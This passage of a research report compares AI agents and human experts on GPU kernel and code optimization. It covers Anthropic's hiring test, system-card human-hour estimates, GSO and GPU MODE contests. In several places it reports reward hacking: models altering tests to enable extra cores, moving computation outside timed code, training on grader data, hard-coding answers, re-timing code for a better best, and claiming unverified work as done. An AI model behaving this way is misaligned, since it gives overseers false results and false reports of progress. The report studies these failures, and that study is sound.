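Newer models have gone far below 1,363 cycles. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold that lets agents plan their own search and keep notes. One agent reached 1,350 cycles, and four agents that shared their notes reached 1,103. With the same model, OpenEvolve, an existing scaffold in which a fixed algorithm chooses the earlier programs the model sees, reached only 2,740.

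In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in five scaffolds, including their own. The kernel from their scaffold took 1,016 cycles after $25 of model use and 960 after $100. At $100, kernels from the other four took between 1,098 and 1,187 cycles, with OpenEvolve's at 1,174, so a much stronger model seems to have made the choice of scaffold less important. Both teams were testing a scaffold they had built, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues report single runs.

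The investment firm Paradigm runs a public leaderboard for the challenge. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* also lists reference runs by models, some of them "one-shot", which apparently means the model worked from a single request.

| Model | Scaffold | Budget | Cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenEvolve | 363 scored programs | 2,740 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CORAL, one agent | 56 scored programs | 1,350 |
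| Claude Opus 4.6 | CORAL, four agents | 596 scored programs | 1,103 |
| GLM 5.2 | OpenCode | 3 hours | 1,990 |
| GLM 5.2 | OpenCode | 48 hours | 1,404 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 4 hours | 999 |
| Claude Opus 5 | AgentDiscover | $100 | 960 |

Paradigm warns that its reference runs are single data points and that others may not be able to reproduce them. Even so, Claude Fable 5 reached 999 cycles, 44% below the best two-hour human score. The model had four hours instead of two, but it began with the slower public starting code.

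Later models also had some advantages over Opus 4.5. The public test file contains Anthropic's earlier results as thresholds, as Mintlify shows, so any agent that opens it learns that 1,363 cycles is possible. Hume had to give Opus 4.5 this kind of hint. People have also been posting detailed solutions since early 2026. Qu and colleagues gave their agents no internet access, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues left web search off for this task, but neither precaution helps if a solution was in a model's training data.

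Anthropic has not published the best human score, so nobody outside the company can tell whether these models have beaten it. Anthropic says only that it is "substantially better" than 1,363, which could mean 1,200 or 1,000. A score of 960 may well be ahead of the best human, but *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* had already stated in early 2026 that a solution below 1,000 was possible.

The public leaderboard doesn't settle the comparison between humans and AI either, because its scores mix human and AI work. sambhavg reached 1,218 cycles in February 2026. Battistela, in *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge*, reached 1,158, which ranked only 32nd on the community leaderboard at the time. Neither score shows how much of the work a person did. Tejo, in *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, didn't know at first what the terms in the task meant,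 but reached 1,474 cycles by working with a chatbot. That was below the 1,487 cycles at which Anthropic invited people to get in touch about a job.

On the first day after the release, Anthropic received several solutions below 1,300 cycles, but in every one a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. According to Anthropic, this can happen because the simulator still contains code for several cores, although the released version deliberately uses only one. A model finds that code, writes a multicore program, gets no speedup, and then enables more cores as if it were fixing a bug. Anthropic now asks people to confirm that the test folder is unchanged. Paradigm runs each submission's instructions on its own copy of the simulator with nine different random inputs and scores it by the worst result.

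### The replacement tests

Once Opus 4.5 had matched the best applicants, Hume needed a new test. Some colleagues suggested banning AI, but he thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and he wanted people to be able to distinguish themselves with the tools they would have at work. Others proposed passing only applicants who did substantially better than Claude Code alone. Hume worried that Claude works too fast for this. An applicant who needs an hour to understand the problem would always be catching up with what Claude had already done, and might do best by letting it do the work.

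He based his first replacement on one of the harder kernel optimizations he had done at Anthropic. He had to transpose a block of data (swap its rows and columns) in a TPU's registers without causing bank conflicts, the memory queues that at first slowed Harris and colleagues' prefix sum. With Claude's help, he turned this into a smaller problem on a simulated machine in less than a day.

Opus 4.5 found an optimization that Hume hadn't thought of, rearranging the whole computation so that the data no longer needed transposing. This wouldn't have worked in the real case, so he changed the problem to rule it out. The model then made progress but missed the most efficient solution, so the test seemed usable at first. To be safe, Hume tried again with more time for the model to think, and the model solved the problem. He attributes this to how often engineers on other platforms have written about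 transposition and bank conflicts.

If he had stopped after the earlier attempt, he would have recorded a failure on a problem that the same model could solve.

For the second replacement, he gave up on making the test resemble the job. He took the idea from Zachtronics puzzle games, in which players program very restricted machines. In *Shenzhen I/O*, for example, a chip holds only about ten instructions and has one or two places to store a number. Players work within these limits using odd tricks, such as using the program's current position to represent information it has no room to store.

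Hume's test is a set of puzzles with a tiny instruction set. Applicants try to solve each one in as few instructions as possible. They get no debugging tools and have to decide whether building some is worth the time. They can use AI, including to build the tools. Opus 4.5 failed on the first puzzle, which Hume rated medium-hard. He then wrote more puzzles and had colleagues who knew the material less well than he did check that they could still beat the model.

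Hume reported that early scores matched the quality of applicants' previous work well, and that one of his most capable colleagues had outscored every applicant up to that point. The best applicant's score can therefore be noticeably lower than what the best available engineer would achieve.

The puzzles are weaker evidence about kernels than the original test. They reward short programs rather than fast ones, and have little to do with moving data or keeping a chip busy. Hume also chose them because Opus 4.5 failed at them, so its failure doesn't show how it would do on unfamiliar optimization problems in general. His post doesn't report results for any other model, and Anthropic has since released several stronger ones.

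## Kernel results converted into estimated human hours

Comparing agents with people directly requires finding people, paying them and waiting for their results, and few organisations will repeat that for every new model. In a cheaper design, the model optimizes a kernel alone, and the tester converts its speedup into human-effort hours, an estimate of how long a skilled person would need to get the same result.

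Anthropic has converted speedups on one kernel task into estimated human hours since Claude Sonnet 3.7. It publishes the scores in its system cards, which describe how it tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 equates a 4x speedup with about one hour of human effort and a 200x speedup with about eight. The model's best run reached 252x, so by Anthropic's estimate a skilled person would have needed more than eight hours to match it.

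Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at the human-hour figures, which could be timings of real engineers or one employee's guess. It also doesn't report the clock time or cost of the model's own runs on the task. The score therefore indicates roughly how much human work the result is worth, but not whether the model or a human expert would be ahead after two hours or eight.

Anthropic describes the task only as a kernel optimization challenge. In 2025 it had three variants, named "hard", "multicore" and "vec". The task may come from Anthropic's hiring test, since the last two names fit the simulated chip in the original version of that test, which had several cores and vector instructions. Anthropic doesn't say so in its descriptions of the task, and the numbers don't match the released test. A 252-fold speedup from that test's 147,734 cycles would leave 585 cycles, while the best published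 result for Opus 4.5 was 1,363. This mismatch doesn't rule out a common origin, because a version with several cores might allow larger speedups.

### Reading hours off two points

Anthropic's threshold for the task in the Opus 4.5 card is 100x, which lies between the two points on the scale. One way to convert it is to draw a straight line through the points on logarithmic axes, where each doubling of the speedup multiplies the hours by the same factor. If s is the speedup, the line is

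hours = (s ÷ 4)^b, with b = log 8 ÷ log 50 ≈ 0.53.

The formula gives the expected 1 hour at 4x and 8 hours at 200x. At 100x it gives 25^0.53, or about 5.5 hours. Each doubling of the speedup takes about 45% more time.

However, the data don't favour that line over other simple curves. The table shows four curves that pass through both of Anthropic's points.

| Curve through the two points | Hours for 100x | Hours for 252x | Hours for 300x |
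| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line, both axes logarithmic | 5.5 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Straight line, both axes ordinary | 4.4 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| Straight line, only the speedup logarithmic | 6.8 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Straight line, only the hours logarithmic | 2.8 | 14.0 | 23.1 |

The threshold could represent about three to seven hours of human work. The points are also rough estimates. The first line puts a 100x speedup at 3.1 hours if a 200x speedup takes a person four hours, and at 9.8 hours if it takes sixteen.

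Three months later, Anthropic added a third point, which shows how little could be inferred from the first two. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 equates a 300x speedup with about 40 human hours. None of the four curves comes close to that figure, and the first predicts about 10 hours.

The new point also changes the hour estimates for results that Anthropic had already published. On a logarithmic line between 200x and 300x, the same 252x result from Opus 4.5 converts to about 20 human hours, compared with 9 before.

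The steep rise is plausible for kernel work. A kernel with a 200x speedup runs in 0.5% of the original time, and one with a 300x speedup runs in 0.33%. The first eight hours therefore remove 99.5% of the running time, and the next 32 remove a third of what remains. But the steepness makes the top of the scale almost useless for conversion, because small changes in speedup produce large changes in the estimated hours. In this last stretch, doubling the speedup would multiply the hours by nearly 16. A speedup of 431x would convert to about 12 hours on the original line and about 170 if the last stretch continued at the same slope. The scale can only place a result in one of four bands: below one hour, between one and eight, between eight and 40, or above 40.

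### The scores from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Mythos 5

The series below starts with the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and ends with the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is available to the public.

| Model | Card with the figure | Scaffold | Best run | Typical run |
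| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | May 2025 | Not stated | About 16x | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Not stated | 41.73x | Median well below 100x |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Not stated | 72.65x | Median well below 100x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Standard | 252.42x | Mean above 100x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Standard | 190x | Mean above 100x |
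| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Experimental | 427x | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Standard | 399.42x | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | June 2026 | Standard | 371.75x | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Standard | 430.93x | Not stated |

The medians in the May 2025 rows are for the hard variant, the only one Anthropic still reports. Anthropic doesn't say which variant produced that month's best runs, so the first three rows may not be strictly comparable with the rest.

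On Anthropic's scale, the best run was equivalent to between one and eight hours of human work in May 2025 and more than 40 hours in April 2026. The gain is large even if the hour estimates are off by a factor of two.

The best run is a generous measure, though, because Anthropic ran every evaluation for the Opus 4.6 card 30 times and usually reported the maximum, while the human estimate presumably describes one engineer doing the job once. The mean is a better guide to a single attempt. For Opus 4.5 it was above 100x, which corresponds to a few hours of human work rather than more than eight. But a few excellent runs can pull the mean up. For example, runs of 250x and 10x would average 130x, even though the second is far below the threshold.

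Maximums are also noisy. If a model finds the decisive trick in one run out of 30 on average, the chance that a batch of 30 runs misses it entirely is (29/30)^30, or about 36%. This may be why Opus 4.6 appears to do worse than Opus 4.5 in the standard scaffold. In a caption in the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic claims substantially higher performance than previous models. This is true of the 427x run and may be true of the average, but Opus 4.6's best run in the standard scaffold was 25% lower than Opus 4.5's.

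Anthropic reports two problems that could have contributed. Using an automated comparison of its evaluation runs, it found that Opus 4.6 sometimes kept changing working solutions and introduced bugs late in the run. Anthropic also discovered that its software had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context when they could use a million. It re-ran the Opus 4.6 evaluations without the limit and still lists 190x.

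Changing the scaffold had a bigger effect than switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The experimental scaffold raised Opus 4.6's best result from 190x to 427x, and the estimated human time from just under eight hours to well over 40. Anthropic concluded that its tools limited the score more than the model did. Two months later, Mythos Preview came close to the same result in the standard scaffold.

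The scores since then are fairly close together, between 372x and 431x. Every kernel has a minimum runtime, so the models may be approaching a limit even though Anthropic calls the score unbounded. If so, better models would score only slightly higher on this task. Outsiders can't check this without the kernels or the theoretical limit.

The standard scaffold also repeatedly prompts the model to consider whether it could do more, which probably raises scores on the hard variant, where the model may use any optimization. The multicore and vec variants used the same kernel but prohibited some optimizations. In those variants, the prompting often led models to break the rules, and the grader accepted the results. Anthropic dropped both variants in November 2025 because their scores reflected both skill and willingness to ignore instructions.

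Best-run scoring can also reward re-timing the same code until a faster measurement appears. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments during an internal optimization job unrelated to the kernel task, and most of them re-timed identical code. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. A 1.4% gain makes no difference to a score near 400x, but it could matter close to the floor, where each real improvement is small.

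### The same method on other research tasks

The kernel task belongs to a suite in which Claude has to improve machine-learning code. Anthropic also sets human-hour equivalents for the other tasks, so readers can roughly compare kernel optimization with other kinds of research.

In one task, the model speeds up code that trains a small language model using only a CPU. An expert's reference solution runs 4x faster than the starting code, a speedup Anthropic equates with four to eight hours of human work. On the kernel task, Anthropic equates a 4x speedup with only one hour, probably because the starting code was less efficient.

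In the forecasting task, Claude builds a model that predicts a time series. Anthropic scores the model by its mean squared error, where lower is better, and equates an error of 5.3 on the hardest variant with 40 hours of human work. In the compiler task, Claude writes a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language from a specification and some test cases. Anthropic equates passing 90% of the complex tests with 40 hours of human work as well.

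| Model | Training code, average speedup | Hard forecasting, error | Compiler, complex tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human equivalent | 4x = 4–8 hours | 5.3 = 40 hours | 90% = 40 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99x | 6.15 | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53x | 5.71 | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34x | 5.86 | 65.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.91x | 4.55 | 77.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.61x | 4.51 | 85.3% |

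As on the kernel task, speedups on training code grew rapidly, from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. These figures are averages over many trials, so a lucky run can't explain the trend. Anthropic gives only one conversion from speedup to hours, so outsiders can tell that 52x represents more than eight hours of human work but not how much more.

The training-code figures also contained a measurement error. Anthropic had been running the task on virtual machines with different processor types, which affected the speedup. In June 2026 it repeated the task for recent models on one fixed type, with about 30 trials each. Compared with the scores in the models' own cards, Opus 4 rose from 2.99x to 3.95x and Mythos Preview from 51.91x to 60.81x, while Opus 4.6 fell from 34x to 30.75x. The figure for Mythos 5 in the table comes from the new setup. Growth over the year is about 15-fold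 on the corrected figures, compared with 17-fold on the original ones. The June card lists different earlier scores for Mythos Preview (42.42x) and Opus 4.6 (30.09x) than their own cards do, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32.64x in the repeat, well below the 50.67x of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In its transcripts, it typically stopped after one round of further optimization and judged the result good enough, though its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. A low speedup can therefore mean that the model gave up too soon, as Opus 4.5 did at first on the hiring test.

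Models reached the human level on kernels before they did on forecasting or the compiler. Opus 4.6 produced a kernel worth more than 40 estimated human hours in the experimental scaffold, but no model up to Opus 4.6 reached the 40-hour level on the hard forecasting variant. Mythos Preview then clearly passed that level. As of June 2026, no model had passed the compiler threshold. This comparison is not quite fair, because Anthropic doesn't mention trying the experimental scaffold on the other tasks.

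On two other tasks with lower thresholds, Opus 4.5 passed the four-hour level for training a simulated four-legged robot to move and the eight-hour level for building a scaffold that helps a weaker model play a text-based game.

Some runs involved cheating. In the training-code task, Mythos Preview found a function outside the timed part of the program and moved the computation there, so the timed part did little more than a lookup. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded runs like these and had people check every top-scoring run.

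### Why passing the suite stopped counting

Anthropic built the suite to show that its models had not reached a capability threshold in its safety policy. The policy at the time required extra precautions for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Such a model should be able to speed up a kernel and improve training code, so Anthropic could conclude that a model that failed at these tasks was below the threshold. It therefore called them "rule-out" evaluations.

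The argument works in only one direction, because passing every task in the suite would not show that a model can do a researcher's whole job. The model could still be unable to choose what to work on, handle vague instructions over several weeks, or cooperate with colleagues.

In May 2025 the suite still served as rule-out evidence, because Opus 4 remained below most of the thresholds. Opus 4.5 crossed most of them six months later, and Anthropic wrote that the tasks were "no longer useful as rule-out evidence". The 427x kernel made the decision about Opus 4.6 harder. Anthropic cited it as a sign that better scaffolds might bring out abilities it hadn't measured, and said its case that the model was below the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model.

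The card places Mythos Preview above the 40-hour level on kernels and forecasting and below it on the compiler. For kernels, this means that the best of a batch of runs produced a result that Anthropic *estimates* at 40 hours or more. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post about the model, takes the card to show that it completed two out of three research tasks that would require more than 40 hours. It is easy to read too much into the kernel result, which doesn't mean that the model can usually be trusted with a week of an engineer's work, since that work rarely comes with an automatic score.

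Anthropic came to rely mainly on its employees' judgment instead. In November 2025 it asked 18 staff members, mostly heavy users of Claude, whether Opus 4.5 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. None thought so, although half reported that it had at least doubled their productivity. In the February survey on Opus 4.6, five of 16 initially said the model could already replace such a researcher or probably would within three months, given better scaffolds. Anthropic went back to those five, found that they had meant something easier or had become more pessimistic, and reported the result as none out of 16. It doesn't mention following up with the other 11, so the follow-up could only lower the number.

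By June 2026, Anthropic was publishing the kernel score only as a comparison with earlier models. For Mythos 5, it relied instead on the pace of its own progress and its staff's everyday use of the model. Among 886 internal uses, Anthropic found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't.

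## Comparisons with expert code when no clock is shared

Anthropic's human-hour scale depends on someone's estimate of what a skilled person could do. Another way to avoid hiring people is to compare the agent's program with code that experts have already written, some of which is among the best anywhere. But the experts may have spent months on it, usually nobody recorded their hours, and the agent can often read their code before it starts. An agent that beats such code has improved on expert work, but a person given the same code and the same amount of time might have improved on it too.

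### From simple PyTorch to FlashAttention

METR's kernel study of early 2025 is one of the easier comparisons, because its agents started from simple PyTorch programs. In the same scaffold, OpenAI's o3-mini alone matched the 1.81x average speedup that three older models had achieved together. Taking the fastest kernel from any model for each problem raised the average to 2.01x. With these kernels, 93% of the programs ran more than 5% faster, but only about one in twenty reached a speedup of 6.5x.

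METR also calculated that optimizing a program with o3-mini saves money overall if the program will run for more than about 27 hours on an H100. A speedup of 1.81 removes about 45% of the runtime, which saves about 12 GPU hours over that period. If a human engineer got the same speedup for 100 times the price, the program would have to run for about 2,700 hours to recover the cost. METR had in mind projects that use only a few hundred dollars of computing and, without an agent, would leave their code as it is rather than hire a kernel engineer.

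METR estimates that the leading AI companies put roughly 100,000 times more resources into optimizing each new model architecture than its agents used. Employees of such companies privately confirmed METR's view that its kernels were far from improving on the companies' state of the art.

METR also asked its agents to adapt FlashAttention 2, one of the best open-source kernels, to new constraints, and they couldn't. The kernel computes attention, the operation in which a language model weighs the tokens of a text against each other. The obvious method writes a large table of scores to main memory. FlashAttention goes through the text in blocks and keeps running totals on the chip, so it never stores the whole table. METR thought an agent of similar design was unlikely ever to write a kernel this sophisticated, partly because the models could only output a limited amount of text.

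Just over a year later, *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reported that an agent at NVIDIA had written an attention kernel faster than two written by experts, FlashAttention-4 and the kernel in NVIDIA's own cuDNN library. Both had taken months of manual work on the same generation of chips. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and worked for seven days without human intervention, exploring more than 500 ideas and saving 40 successive versions.

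On causal attention, where each token can use only earlier ones, the agent's kernel was 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN. On non-causal attention, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long texts, and the difference on shorter ones was within measurement noise.

The agent's seven days are not comparable with the experts' months of work, because the agent started from what the experts had produced. It had the source code of FlashAttention-4, along with NVIDIA's programming guides and hardware documentation. The experts had to work out how to divide the job between groups of threads, and the agent could build on their solution. A fairer comparison would be with how much the FlashAttention-4 developers could improve their code in one more week.

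The agent also had a narrower job. Chen and colleagues tuned the kernel on the same settings they later used to compare it: one head size, four text lengths, and only the forward pass. A library has to serve many other cases. But the agent needed only 30 more minutes to adapt the kernel to grouped-query attention, a common variant, and the adapted kernel beat cuDNN by up to 7.0%.

NVIDIA took these measurements itself, averaging ten runs with the timing script from the FlashAttention-4 project, and it had little reason to make its own cuDNN library look slow.

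### Matching a developer's change to real software

In *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) took their expert code from the history of open-source software. They looked for changes that had made a program much faster, restored the program to its earlier state, and asked an agent to speed it up. The 102 tasks come from ten codebases, including the Python libraries NumPy and Pandas. The tasks run on ordinary processors and aren't GPU kernels, but about 60% require changes outside Python, often in the lower-level languages that performance engineers use.

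The agent succeeds on a task if the program still passes its correctness tests and runs at least 95% as fast as the developer's version. If the developer cut the runtime from 10 seconds to 2, the agent has to cut it to about 2.1 seconds or less. A version that takes 4 seconds fails, even though it is 2.5 times as fast as the original.

Each task has several speed tests, and Shetty and colleagues combine them with a harmonic mean. For speedups of 0.1 and 1,000, the geometric mean is 10, even though one of the tests now runs ten times slower. The harmonic mean is

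2 ÷ (1/0.1 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.2,

so an agent can't make up for a badly slowed test with a spectacular result on another.

The agent gets three hours per task. The developer's hours are unknown, because a codebase's history records the change but not the time spent on it. The developer had to notice that a large speedup was possible, while the agent can infer this from being given the task. Hume's hint to Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's hiring test contained little more than the fact that a large speedup was possible. But the developer probably knew the codebase well, and the agent has to learn it within the three hours.

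In May 2025, every model tested succeeded on less than 5% of the tasks in a single attempt. Claude 4, the best of them, produced a working program for 70% of the tasks, but almost never one as fast as the developer's. Even when Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini a description of the developer's strategy, it succeeded on only 5.7%.

Low-level code was the main weakness. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini solved 21% of the tasks that needed only Python and 4% of the rest. Shetty and colleagues' project page includes an example from Pillow, an image library. The developer had written vector instructions by hand to blend images faster, whereas o4-mini only changed the compiler settings. In another Pillow task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did write vector instructions, but they accessed memory unsafely at the edges of the image and crashed the program.

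Newer models do much better. In late 2025, the GSO team announced that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. By July 2026, Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting at 42.4%, and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%. Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 is about four tasks. The list has no scores for Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5.

The best model listed matches the speed of the developer's code on a little under half of the tasks, in one attempt of at most three hours. This result does not show that developers would win the remaining tasks in a three-hour contest. Many developers would also fail to match a colleague's best work in an unfamiliar codebase in that time, though nobody has tested how many.

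Some of the successes aren't genuine. Models are told to make general improvements and not to tune for the specific inputs in the test script (Epoch AI's *GSO* reproduces the prompt), but they have submitted programs that store answers in advance or interfere with the testing software. Many of these miss the 95% threshold because crude tricks are often not fast enough, but some pass every test. In November 2025 the team released an automatic detector, and the GSO leaderboard now has a second score that penalizes the cases it catches. The Stanford list doesn't specify which score it uses, so the genuine success rates may be somewhat lower.

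### A contest the humans had already finished

GPU MODE, an online community of kernel programmers, holds public contests in which everyone optimizes the same kernel and uses the same scorer. Contestants have weeks or months and can submit many times. One contest for AMD chips ran for two months, and GPU MODE counted over 30,000 submissions from at least 163 teams, or more than 180 per team if the count of teams is about right. The best kernels were faster than those in AMD's own library, so a kernel that beats a chip maker's library may still be slower than the best contest entries.

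Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, entered the TriMul contest, named for an operation in the protein-structure model AlphaFold, after the human contestants had finished. Their system, TTT-Discover, keeps training a language model while it works on a single problem. In each of 50 rounds, the model writes 512 kernels, many of them starting from promising earlier ones. The system times them all and adjusts the model to make kernels like the fastest ones more likely. The 25,600 attempts cost about $500 in total with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

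| Chip | Best human entry (microseconds) | TTT-Discover (microseconds) | Reduction in runtime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA A100 | 4,532 | 2,198 | 51% |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1,371 | 1,161 | 15% |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1,039 | 914 | 12% |
| AMD MI300X | 2,516 | 1,556 | 38% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues claim an improvement of more than 15% on every chip, but their own timings give only 12% on the B200.

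These results have better outside checks than most claims of this kind. The official leaderboard timed the A100 and H100 kernels. A server fault prevented submissions for the other two chips, so the team ran GPU MODE's scoring system itself and the organisers verified the results. Three organisers also reviewed the code and found that it used a similar strategy to the best human entries but executed it better, fusing more steps together to move less data. They warned that the kernel stores intermediate values at a lower precision, which the contest allows but might cause numerical problems in a full model.

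TTT-Discover had only one close human rival on the H100, where the second-best human kernel took 73% longer to run than the best. We don't know how many hours the human contestants spent, and they had no chance to respond to TTT-Discover's results. TTT-Discover's training also mattered a great deal, because the untrained model, given the same number of independent attempts, produced an H100 kernel slower than the fifth-best human one.

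In a second GPU MODE contest, on an attention kernel for AMD chips, the best human kernel was slightly faster than TTT-Discover's on all three machines the team used, though not by a statistically significant margin. The team had tuned its kernels on NVIDIA chips because it couldn't rent enough AMD ones, and this probably made the kernels somewhat slower.

Other teams soon claimed faster TriMul kernels in two February 2026 papers, *Aster* and *K-Search*. *Aster* reports 1,114 microseconds on an H100 after 70 rounds of search that started from the best program of an earlier 94-round run. *K-Search* reports 1,030 microseconds after 300 rounds, half with GPT-5.2 and half with Gemini 3 Pro. Submissions had closed by then, so the *K-Search* team ran the official scorer on its own machines.

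Small differences between such results mean little. In October 2026, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) retimed two of the kernels, without changing their code, using three versions of the Triton compiler.

| Triton version | *K-Search* kernel (microseconds) | TTT-Discover kernel (microseconds) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3.1 | 1,131 | 1,262 | 10% |
| 3.4.0 | 1,169 | 1,229 | 5% |
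| 3.6.0 | 1,154 | 1,164 | 1% |

Changing only the compiler version shifts the TTT-Discover kernel's runtime by about 8%, roughly half of its lead over the best human entry on the H100.

*EurekAgent* (2026) avoids this problem by timing every kernel on the same A100. Its best kernel was 4.3% faster than the strongest leaderboard entry and 10.8% faster than TTT-Discover's, which implies that the leaderboard entry was 6% or 7% faster than TTT-Discover's kernel. That entry could be the work of a person, an agent or both, and once agents submit to a leaderboard, its top entry can't be used to measure how fast a kernel people can write.

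### A contest for agents and the people who direct them

In May 2026 Mark Saroufim, one of the GPU MODE organisers who reviewed TTT-Discover's kernels, gave a keynote at the machine-learning systems conference MLSys. According to Modular, a software company unrelated to METR's scaffold of the same name, he showed novices using agents to write kernels that could have ranked near the top of contests. He also showed agents cheating on benchmarks, and argued that scorers should be strict enough not to rely on good faith.

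The same conference held a contest centered on AI agents, in which teams had to produce kernels for running language models on NVIDIA's B200. According to *MLSys 2026 Competition*, teams could have up to five people and were offered free computing credits. The baselines came out on 9 February and the deadline was 24 April, so teams had more than ten weeks to work with them. The contest had a "full-agent" mode, in which the agent makes all the decisions, and an "agent-assisted" mode, in which people choose the direction and the agent writes the code. It had no mode for kernels written by hand.

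*SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a University of Washington team won three awards in a contest with 245 submissions. The team used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and no person wrote or edited the kernel code. For one kind of attention kernel, the team came first in full-agent mode and second in agent-assisted mode.

The names of the awards suggest that the contest ranked assisted and autonomous entries separately. If so, the placings don't show which kernel was faster, although Kamahori and colleagues present the assisted entry as finishing behind the autonomous one. Their human input was brief but expert. Most of it was single sentences, such as a suggestion to check the bank-conflict counter, which a novice wouldn't know to make.

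*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), which covers another agent-assisted entry, calls human effort "central" because people designed the scaffold, chose the reference code, set the testing budget and made the final decision on each kernel. It explicitly does not claim that a model can solve kernel optimization by itself.

The placings therefore measure the combined performance of a team, its scaffold and its agent over weeks. They are good evidence that people can now win a serious contest without writing the kernel code themselves. It is unknown how an unaided expert would have placed.

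Some of the work has since been tested outside the contest. LMSYS's *Agent-Assisted SGLang Development* (2026) names a different project, kernel-design-agents, as the contest's winning solution, which is possible because there were several tracks. Developers then applied the same workflow to SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, and SGLang has merged some of the resulting kernels. Its maintainers have more reason than a contest scorer to reject a fragile kernel because they will have to maintain the code.

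### Kernels from a working cluster

Most contests pick one operation and a few input sizes, but a company that serves models needs dozens of operations to run fast at many sizes. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) says that generated kernels are still difficult to bring into working systems, and offers a shared format for defining, testing and deploying them.

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) measures this gap using 30 operations and 440 input sizes taken from the records of a whole production cluster. The score is the share of the hardware's theoretical speed that a kernel reaches, weighted toward the most important operations. Six leading coding agents scored at most about 10%, which is equivalent to a kernel taking ten times as long as the chip needs.

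Hand-tuned kernels also fall short of the theoretical limit, so this doesn't mean that the agents' kernels were ten times slower than the experts'. But the result is much less flattering to agents than those from TriMul or attention, where each team ran a large search on one famous kernel.

The paper attributes most of the shortfall to missing specialist knowledge rather than weak coding. To supply that knowledge, the same team built an agent with a store of expert advice, reference kernels and open-source practice. In a case study, its kernels matched or beat hand-tuned ones already in production. The team ran this comparison itself, and it covers far less than the full benchmark. Human time also went into both sides, since experts tuned the production kernels and much of what the agent could look up had taken experts years to learn.

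## How the time budget changes who is ahead

The time limit can determine whether people or agents do better on the same problem. In METR's 2024 results, averaged across all of RE-Bench, agents started faster, but people had overtaken them by the eighth hour. On the kernel task, an agent still had the best result after eight hours. The average curve is therefore a poor guide to kernel optimization, but METR's interviews and later posts don't include a separate curve for that task.

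### A slow start and a fast one

People made little progress in the first two hours, Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution. They spent most of that time understanding the problem, learning the code and reading about common approaches. An agent would write a first solution in about three minutes, run it, and make some progress within 15. After two hours the human scores climbed steeply. According to METR, people averaged 0.64 by the eighth hour, on the scale where 1 matches the reference solution. With the same eight hours, the agents ranked between roughly the 10th and 40th percentile of the human experts.

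On Hume's hiring test, reading takes applicants about half of the two hours. Suppose a problem takes an hour to read and understand, however long the contest lasts. A two-hour limit then leaves one hour for optimization, and an eight-hour limit leaves seven. Quadrupling the limit gives a person seven times as much time to optimize, while an agent that reads the code in a few minutes gets only about four times as much. People would therefore catch up somewhat even if both sides worked equally well after reading. A kernel specialist who already knew Triton would have less to read and probably catch up sooner.

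Progress within a single long agent run also levels off. In her talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's Beth Barnes compared the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some of the better human attempts. The people were still improving at the end, while the agent was gaining very little from its extra hours. Barnes suspects that mistakes accumulate, because a model continues from the record of what it has done so far. After one wrong turn, it's working from a slightly confused history, and recovering takes effort.

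Parikh saw similar behavior, with agents repeatedly returning to the approach they had tried first. He doesn't think they were running out of memory. METR's scaffold shortened long outputs and saved the full text in files, and he couldn't recall an agent ever opening one of those files.

### Sixteen short attempts

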